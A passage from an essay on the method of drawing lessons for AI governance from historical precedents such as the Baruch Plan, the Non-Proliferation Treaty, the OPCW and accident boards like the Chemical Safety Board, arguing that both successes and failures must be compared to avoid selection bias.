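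But studying only failures has the opposite weakness. Cold War tension can't fully explain why the Baruch Plan failed, because the IAEA, the hotline and the Non-Proliferation Treaty were all created during the Cold War. Researchers have to compare the failure with those successes to learn what made the difference. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a treaty needs both superpowers to gain from it, and their explanation is more convincing because they contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

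Advocates can also say that they never claimed a success rate. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* describes studying precedents as a way to stimulate the imagination, find clues about what is likely to happen and suggest possible policies. Geddes would accept much of this, because she thinks studies of successful cases are ideal for working out in detail how something happened and for suggesting causes that others can test. A single success can also refute the claim that something is impossible. For example, rival states have admitted the OPCW's inspectors, so it is wrong to say that they will never admit any.

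Failures are just as useful to a designer. The Chemical Safety Board's experience suggests that Senator Markey's bill should state what happens if most of its AI board's seats are empty, and that the board needs funding that is hard to cut off. Neither suggestion depends on how often accident boards succeed.

Finally, critics choose their cases too. *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy* (Brands and Suri, 2016) describes how the American government argued about Afghanistan in 2009. White House officials who doubted the case for a bigger war were reading a history of Vietnam that warned against gradual escalation. The Pentagon favoured one claiming that the army had learned how to fight in Vietnam and then lost support at home. Each side picked the account of the same war that suited it.

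The same objection applies to the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Safety Board, since both are well known for their troubles. Even if each of 50 institutions had an 80 per cent chance of success, a critic would be almost certain to find two failures. Two failures are therefore no better evidence of the overall rate than four successes. They are useful mainly when each is paired with a similar success, such as the Chemical Safety Board with the NTSB, so that a reader can see what the two had in common and how they differed.

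A fairer test of accident boards would list every one that a national government has founded in any industry, define success in advance, and then check whether the boards that met the preconditions did better. There are probably enough boards to make this worthwhile. But governments have created only a handful of international weapons inspectorates, which is too few to give a reliable success rate however the cases are chosen.
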